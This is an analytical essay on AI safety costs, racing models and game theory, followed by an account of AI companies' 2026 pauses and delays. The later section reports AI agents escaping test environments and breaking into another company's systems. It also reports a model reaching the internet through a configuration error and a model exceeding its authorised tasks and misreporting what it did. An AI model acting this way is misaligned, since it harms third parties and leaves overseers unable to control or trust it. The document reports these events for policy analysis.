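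The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents, and that they need not keep a person involved in every decision, but he doubts that intelligence comes from agency. He thinks the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a model to predict fixed data. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into such an "intelligence forklift", with a light adapter on top to make it a useful chatbot. That estimate predates today's reasoning models, for which the later stages of training matter more. If he is still broadly right, a developer could spend most of its computation on a non-agentic predictor and add a small agentic part. LawZero's plan to build agents on its Predictor has the same structure. Barak's argument counters Gwern's point about learning but not the one about speed, since customers may be paying mainly for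 the part that acts.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

The physicist Max Tegmark believes that controllable AI tools could bring transformative advances in health care, climate and development without the dangers of more autonomous AI. Sytsma (2025) estimates what an economy would give up by limiting itself to such tools in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In Sytsma's Tool World, AI never replaces workers, but it makes each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive. In Agent World, an AI agent can take over any job and do the work of one to ten people. The number of agents grows with spending on computing, and the agents become able to replicate themselves sometime between 2026 and 2030. Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain quantities.

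| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy is 3.55 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. Much of this gap comes from a minority of simulations with explosive growth. An economy growing at the median rate of 4.6 per cent for 20 years would end up only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2 per cent. Tool World's economy is larger in about 2 per cent of the simulations.

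Agent World grows faster than Tool World because Sytsma lets the human population limit growth only in Tool World, and he says the gap is unsurprising. Someone who shares Tegmark's hopes would dispute that tools add only 0.2 percentage points to growth. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption. His figures therefore estimate the cost of giving up agents that already work as intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that agents will. Even so, he calculates that Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other benefits were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output. He considers this a fairly low bar because the risks might include human extinction.

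Delay is expensive in his model too. Having agents that can replicate themselves one year sooner is worth about 60 per cent of a year's output in the median case, with a range of 20 to 380 per cent.

These are costs to a whole economy, and a developer's own costs may come sooner. In Sytsma's simulations, agents add little to growth while they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, so society loses little at first by staying with tools. But a company that sells only tools could lose customers within months.

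### The likely tax on each kind of design

The evidence suggests that adding safeguards to conventional models has only small drawbacks. A narrow filter increases computing by around 1 per cent. Safety training lowers scores on standard tests by between zero and about nine points, depending on the method, so a developer that chooses well can avoid most of that loss. A more persistent problem is that safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests. These drawbacks alone should not stop a willing developer from using either safeguard. But neither makes a system safe by design, and there are no comparable measurements for designs that might.

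An agent that runs behind LawZero's Predictor needs extra computation, and the amount depends on how large the Predictor has to be. If checking each action took as much computation as running the agent, the tax would be 100 per cent by Leike's measure. Bengio expects it to be lower, and Anthropic's experience suggests engineers could reduce it further. Gwern's argument about speed is weak here, because the agent would be waiting for a program rather than a person.

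Russell's machines would delay their users whenever they stopped to ask a question. The delay would be small for a machine that had already learned its owner's preferences, and much larger for one working quickly in unfamiliar situations, where its questions would also be most useful. Nobody has built one of these machines at a large enough scale to measure the delay.

A Scientist AI sold only as a tool would probably cost its developer the most. The developer would have to pay for a new training run and stay out of the market for agents, however good the system's answers were. A company that earns most of its money from agents could lose most of its revenue. Developers willing to adopt the Scientist AI are therefore much more likely to use it as a component of their agents than as a replacement for them.

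## How competition changes the choice of willing developers

A developer can spend six months on safety and still finish first if it is a year ahead of its rivals, but not if it is only a month ahead. The safety tax a willing developer can accept therefore depends on its lead and on what the developers behind it would do to catch up.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this competition as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c + (1 − s), so skipping precautions raises its score, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

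A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the second team can expect s(1 − e). Holding back is at least as good when

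s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety to min(1, Δ/e), where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, its safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. The second team loses in all of these cases, and the leader cuts its precautions only because the second team could otherwise gain by cutting its own.

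Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The risk is higher with five because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives the leader a reason to cut corners. Later findings differ on how general this result is. Jensen and colleagues cite a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk,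 except in fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

### A rival that always refuses

The teams in this model are willing developers because each holds back when winning isn't worth the danger, which a refusing developer would not do. The extension below is simple arithmetic on the model and does not appear in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Suppose the second team always chooses zero safety. Its score is then its capability plus 1, and the leader can beat it only with a safety level below its lead, Δ. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is at most 0.2 and the chance of disaster is at least 80 per cent, whatever the enmity. A rival that refuses safety therefore has the same effect as a willing one with an enmity of 1. If the leader insisted on complete safety, the refusing team would win and disaster would be certain.

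The leader can adopt more safety and still win if safety lowers its score by less. Let t be the score that a team gives up by going from no safety to complete safety, so that its score is c + t(1 − s). Armstrong and colleagues in effect set t at 1. Against a rival that refuses safety constraints, the leader can choose any safety level below Δ/t and still win, so it can win with complete safety only if its lead, Δ, exceeds t. A lead of 0.2 allows complete safety if t is 0.1, but only a safety level just under 0.5 if t is 0.4. The same rule applies when developers measure both the lead and t in months.

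All this assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model as a static game in which only the winner's safety determines the likelihood of disaster. But real developers keep working after a rival finishes. A refusing developer may finish an unsafe system six months after the leader finishes a safe one. Winning then helps only if the leader can use those months to prepare defences or have the other project stopped.

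If every developer can cause a disaster, one developer's adoption of a safe design reduces the total risk much less. Jensen and colleagues make this assumption in their main model, where each developer's risk is independent of the others'. For example, three developers that each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster create a combined risk of 27 per cent. If one of them adopts a perfectly safe design, the risk falls only to 19 per cent.

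*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds something similar for laboratories that choose how fast to go. In an illustrative case, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A rule that bound all three to a slower pace would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts that pace, the others slow down partway, and the industry gets only some of the benefit. If all three kept racing but had to spend 25 per cent of their computing on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent.

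Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The laboratories choose a pace rather than a design, but a safe design that slows development would give a laboratory much the same choice.

### When everyone learns how to be safer

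*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which reducing the safety tax may not reduce the danger. Modeling Cooperation, the group that helped to build the app, illustrates the problem with a story in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company and government. A few years later in the story, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as they were before the discovery.

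The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Seat belts and bicycle helmets may have this effect, but it usually cancels only part of their benefit. Competition makes the effect stronger. A company that learns to build a product more safely can instead build a more capable one that is as dangerous as the original, and it may need to do so to keep up with a rival that has made the same discovery.

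A game simpler than the one in the app shows how the benefit can disappear completely. Two developers each choose a level of performance p, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. If a developer wins, its system causes a disaster with probability r = kp, where k is the risk per unit of performance. Winning safely is worth 1 to the developer, and losing or causing a disaster is worth 0.

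When the developers are evenly matched, one that raises its performance by 1 per cent increases its chance of winning from 50 to about 50.25 per cent, a relative gain of half a per cent. The same increase in performance reduces the chance that its system is safe by about r/(1 − r) per cent, where r is the risk that the system is unsafe. The developer keeps raising performance until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when r/(1 − r) = 0.5, or when the risk is one third.

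This result does not depend on the value of k. If k is 1 per cent, each developer chooses a performance of about 33. If a discovery known to both halves k, each doubles its performance to about 67, and the risk is still one third. If either developer kept its performance at 33, its AI would be safer, but its rival would have a better chance of winning.

The benefit returns if developers cannot raise their performance further. Suppose nobody knows how to build a system with a performance above 50. After the first discovery, both developers stop at 50, and the risk is 25 per cent. A second discovery that halves k again reduces the risk to 12.5 per cent, because performance stays at 50. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, since such companies are already building the most capable systems they can. Companies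 that are holding back for safety may respond to a small improvement by holding back less.

Complete cancellation depends on the exact formulas, and the example was chosen to produce it. According to Modeling Cooperation, a discovery could even increase total risk in the full model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are highly unlikely to apply in practice. But the model leaves out the possibility that safety research helps developers build more capable systems, which would move the limit on performance and bring back some of the risk.

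A design that was safe at any level of performance would avoid this problem, because k would be zero and developers could not gain performance by accepting more danger. The existing proposals still allow that trade. A company under pressure could adopt LawZero's design, announce that it had done so, and then raise the guardrail's threshold until its product was as fast and permissive as its rival's. Counting adopters would therefore overstate how much safer the industry had become.

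### Helping a developer that is behind

A government might offer developers cheap computing power, hoping they would spend some of it on safety. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, this can backfire if θ is high, meaning that systems become much harder to make safe as their performance rises.

Cheaper computing lets a developer buy more performance and more safety. Suppose it doubles its spending on each, and that performance and the direct effect of safety spending both grow with the square root of computing. The odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5 but worsen by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5, because in the second case the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes. The two effects balance at θ = 1. Above that value, making computing more expensive for everyone would increase safety.

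Jensen and colleagues then consider two unequal developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same computing power. They halve the price one developer pays and calculate how both respond. When θ is low, developers give up little by being safe, and subsidizing the laggard does more good than subsidizing the leader. A subsidy for the leader would widen the gap and push the laggard to compromise on safety.

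When θ is high, a subsidy for the laggard reduces safety. It brings the laggard close enough to threaten the leader, so the leader moves spending from safety to performance to stay ahead. The laggard is still behind, so it also has good reason to skimp on safety. A subsidy for the leader does less harm because it relieves some of the pressure to compete, although at the highest values of θ subsidising nobody would be best. The same mechanism appears in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a smaller lead results in less safety.

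The results also depend on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, helping the leader is better whenever θ is above −1, including every case where more capable systems are harder to make safe. If any developer can cause one, the laggard's precautions also matter, and helping the leader is better only at higher values of θ.

Subsidizing the developer that cares more about safety can also backfire. A reckless rival is more likely to respond by cutting corners, and the subsidized developer may be unable to make up for the lost safety. A rival that fears disasters more may respond without giving up much safety. Subsidizing the cautious developer is more reliable when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster.

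In the model, a large enough subsidy for a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can devote its cheap computing to safety. This assumes that developers care about winning and gain nothing from better performance itself, and that the rivals spend only what they expect to get back. A developer that refuses safety constraints, however, might finish an unsafe system even with no hope of finishing first. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. Without an estimate of θ for frontier AI, a government could not tell which of these cases it was in.

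### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

If all the developers would be better off with everyone using the safe design, they might agree to adopt it. Whether the agreement would hold depends on what each developer would gain by breaking it.

Game theorists describe such situations with four payoffs. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the standard letters for them. R is the reward when both sides cooperate, T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, P is the punishment when both defect, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, R > T and P > S, so each side wants to do what the other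 does.

The size of the danger can turn one game into the other. Imagine two developers that each earn 10 if both adopt a safe design. A developer that drops the design while its rival keeps it takes 6 from the rival. Each unsafe system also adds to both developers' expected losses from a disaster. If the danger is mild, the first unsafe system adds 3 to each developer's expected loss and the second adds 1. If it is severe, they add 8 and 2. The second adds less because the first may already have ruined everyone.

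| One developer's payoff | Mild danger | Severe danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt (R) | 10 | 10 |
| It drops the design and the rival adopts (T) | 13 | 8 |
| Neither adopts (P) | 6 | 0 |
| It adopts and the rival does not (S) | 1 | −4 |

The mild case is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies drop the design and earn 6, and a promise to adopt it is worthless unless somebody can enforce it. In the severe case, neither company wants to be the first to drop the design, so an agreement would hold without enforcement as long as each believed the other would keep it. With these numbers, a company should adopt the design only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

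In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that the stag hunt is the easier problem. Any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some changes, such as greater trust between companies, would solve only the stag hunt. In the mild case above, a company would drop the design even if it were certain its rival would adopt it.

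Analysts disagree about which game describes the race to build the most advanced AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Each country should prefer that neither builds superintelligence, because the race could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls or disrupt a state's internal politics. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

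The two analyses are closer than their titles suggest, because in both the answer depends on how the danger compares with the prize. In practice, players act on what they believe about the danger, so a government that thinks it is exaggerated will act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it is wrong about the danger. Amodei and Hassabis have said they would stop if everyone else agreed to stop, but this doesn't show which game they are in, since players in both games prefer mutual restraint to a race.

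In the assurance game, a willing developer keeps the safe design if its rival is also willing, but drops it if the rival refuses. In the severe case, a willing developer that knows its rival will never adopt the design gets 0 by dropping it and −4 by keeping it. Evidence that the danger is severe may persuade a group of willing developers to adopt the design, but it can fail to persuade them once one developer is certain to refuse.

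Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops this point for a race that has already begun. Each side expects the other to deploy, so it faces the loss from a shared catastrophe whether it waits or deploys, and that loss cancels out when it compares the two options. In the example above, the willing company faces the loss of 8 from the rival's unsafe system either way, and its choice would be the same if the loss were 800. It drops the design because doing so gains 6 in business and adds only 2 in danger. Tan finds that a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy despite expecting to lose by it, and predicts that smaller disasters will not frighten them into stopping.

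The argument holds only if a developer's own choice makes little difference to the chance of catastrophe. If the second unsafe system in the example added more than 6 to the expected loss, the willing company would keep the safe design even if its rival refused to. It would also keep the safe design if a safe system could protect its owner from an unsafe one. Tan also assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing. A company that expected a decent profit from second place would have less reason to match a leader that took reckless risks.

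### People playing companies

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race mathematically and assumes that safe developers might turn unsafe when they see others getting ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people behave in such a race.

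In an experiment, participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

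Unsafe choices carried a private risk that only the winner of the race faced. The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

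The table gives the expected points over a race of average length for players who never change their choice, followed by the share of participants' choices that were Unsafe from the second round onwards.

| Maximum private risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
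| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe choices by participants | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

If players had to commit to one choice for the whole race, it would be an assurance game at both of the higher risk levels. Two Safe players would earn 59 each, and neither could gain by switching. But the participants could change their choice every round. A player who chose Unsafe once and Safe for the rest of a nine-round race would beat an always-Safe opponent by half a step and take the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the chance of a setback would be only about 7 per cent. Always playing Safe is therefore never stable in the full game. When a slight lead wins the whole prize, taking one small shortcut can be worth almost as much as taking every shortcut, and is much less dangerous to the person taking it.

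Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by each participant's choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but these attitudes did not predict it. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. That group played Unsafe more often than the other two, so participants were not indifferent to risk.

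The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The researchers chose these analyses after the two hypotheses had failed. The clearest pattern was that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. In the most detailed analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a participant who had just played Safe would choose Unsafe in the next round. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, although this result was weaker.

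The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when first-round choices were excluded (p = 0.11). But participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again the further ahead they were. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the effects of the opponent's choice and of race position both narrowly missed significance.

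Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations may not be causal. A player's choice in one round depends on everything that has happened in the race so far, so the apparent effect of an opponent's last move may partly reflect the earlier history between them.

The experiment shows that Unsafe play can be common among people with no special taste for risk, even when they stand to lose everything they have won. It cannot measure how much of this play competition causes, because every participant had a rival. The tendency to copy an opponent is the finding most likely to hold outside this game, since people also do this in many experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. This tendency also fits the idea of a willing developer, whose caution depends on what others do.

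Companies differ from the participants in ways that could change the result in either direction. Each participant made each choice alone, within two minutes, for a bonus of at most £5. A company has a board, safety staff and a reputation to protect, and it may be able to talk to its rivals, which the participants couldn't do. But its managers face investors and customers who may leave if it falls behind.

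The most important difference between the experiment and a real AI race is who bears the harm. In the experiment, a setback affected only the winner, so a player could avoid all danger by losing. In an additional mathematical analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han find that a cautious strategy, which starts with Safe and then copies the opponent, is stable at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. It does well against an Unsafe opponent partly because the cautious player stays half a step behind and escapes the setback. A company that came second to a developer whose AI caused a global disaster would still be harmed. The experiment may therefore make caution look more attractive than it would be in a race with shared risks.

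The results also depend on who is playing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models follow more extreme policies than people do in the same kind of race. Results from online volunteers may therefore not apply to other kinds of players, including companies that let AI systems make some of their development decisions.

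## What AI companies did in 2026 when caution was costly

The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment played for a bonus of at most £5. In 2026, several AI companies had to decide whether to slow down when far more money was at stake and rivals were a few months behind. Their decisions show how much delay and expense a developer will accept for safety, and whether it will accept them before its rivals do. They test premise 2 only indirectly, because nobody offered the companies a finished safe-by-design system.

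### Restraint that depends on rivals

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models' capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards.

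Anthropic dropped this commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites Anthropic's argument that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them. A leader faces this problem when its lead is shorter than the delay that safety requires. The argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, which is a judgment Anthropic is making about itself.

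The old pledge was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who pushed for the February revision from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so the February revision made an existing condition much more prominent. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

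Many people inside the companies would like their rivals to be bound too. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary, so signing did not commit any company to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, but in text quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* (Mowshowitz), it expected the need to arise "at some point in the future".

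Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Eleven weeks later there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reprinted from Axios. In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei wrote that only a legal mandate could make every developer comply. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded the same day by calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

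One would expect these statements from willing developers in an assurance game. But a company that wanted to race could say the same things without giving anything up, because a promise to slow down when everyone else does isn't binding until every rival agrees. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, calls an Anthropic pledge of this kind from June "a pledge that never has to be kept". David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, suspects a commercial motive. Ya Libnan quotes his objection that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of the rules Amodei wants, while the many smaller developers cannot. A company gives better evidence of willingness when it gives something up even though its rivals have agreed to nothing.

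### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, as it recounts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and soon restored a more restricted way of running code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. If that hold began on 20 July, it lasted about five and a half weeks. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations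 in the meantime.

OpenAI says the work involved great cost and delay but gives no figure for the cost. It estimates that its expanded monitoring, in which automated investigators examine what a model does and as much of its reasoning as they can see, adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. That is twice the performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. However, much of this extra computing power is used in OpenAI's own research, where the company has no customers to lose.

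OpenAI was preparing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

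Under OpenAI's rules, the rating required stronger safeguards but did not prohibit release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. OpenAI went from its first public warning to release in 27 days. It reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. Other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5 per cent.

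A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It told teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of the pause.

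This pause covered more of OpenAI's research than the summer pause, but OpenAI kept developing its products. On 29 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

On 28 September, OpenAI also said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involved a trade-off. According to Mint, the new model was less prone to "laziness" on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised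 actions. An agent that gives up early is less useful, so here the safety tax was a loss of performance. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, so the gap in its product line was short.

### Anthropic's delays

According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta had each reported models escaping from test environments. The UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber testing, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

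The company's longest delay came earlier in the year. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Tech Trenches quotes this statement and complains that Anthropic mentioned the delay only months afterwards. If Amodei's account is right, this is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer giving up some of its lead to be cautious. The delay began in the month when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so the company did not stop holding models back when it changed its policy.

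The November essay disclosed another delay, in which Anthropic put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to guard the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead.

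Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. If these transfers last beyond January, they could slow the company more than the delay does.

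Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's account of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. There is some indirect evidence. In its October filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that the company delayed something.

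The six-week delay is also less impressive given how fast Anthropic is moving. The research group METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If all progress stopped for six weeks in a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would still equal 92 weeks of progress at the old rate. Anthropic should lose less than six weeks of progress, since only one part of development has stopped.

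### Doubts about a full pause

Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes halting it. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing it was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland thinks such a long slowdown probably requires an international deal, since Amodei puts the US lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. He would pause research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations. If the negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research, but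 as slowly as possible without losing.

### What prompted the restraint

OpenAI's first pause followed harm to another company and a serious breach of its own network, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Earlier signs of risk had not led it to pause. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent getting onto the internet without permission. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team repaired the affected system and evaluations resumed. The leaders handling that outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI now says some of the early signs should have led to a response sooner. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman calls the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

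OpenAI reacted faster after the July break-in. In September, it halted far more work over a much smaller escape. It also slowed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before either model had done any known damage. Anthropic says that no incident caused its November delay. Companies therefore sometimes held back in 2026 before any harm occurred, but most of the year's restraint came after July, and nobody can tell how much of it would have happened without the break-in.

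Many of these decisions also served the company. Businesses will not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Stolen weights would endanger the public, but Anthropic would also lose its most valuable asset. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

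Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as his own company does. Anthropic seems willing to wait longer if other laboratories must too, but a company would also propose such a rule if it expected Congress to do nothing.

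### What rivals did during the pauses

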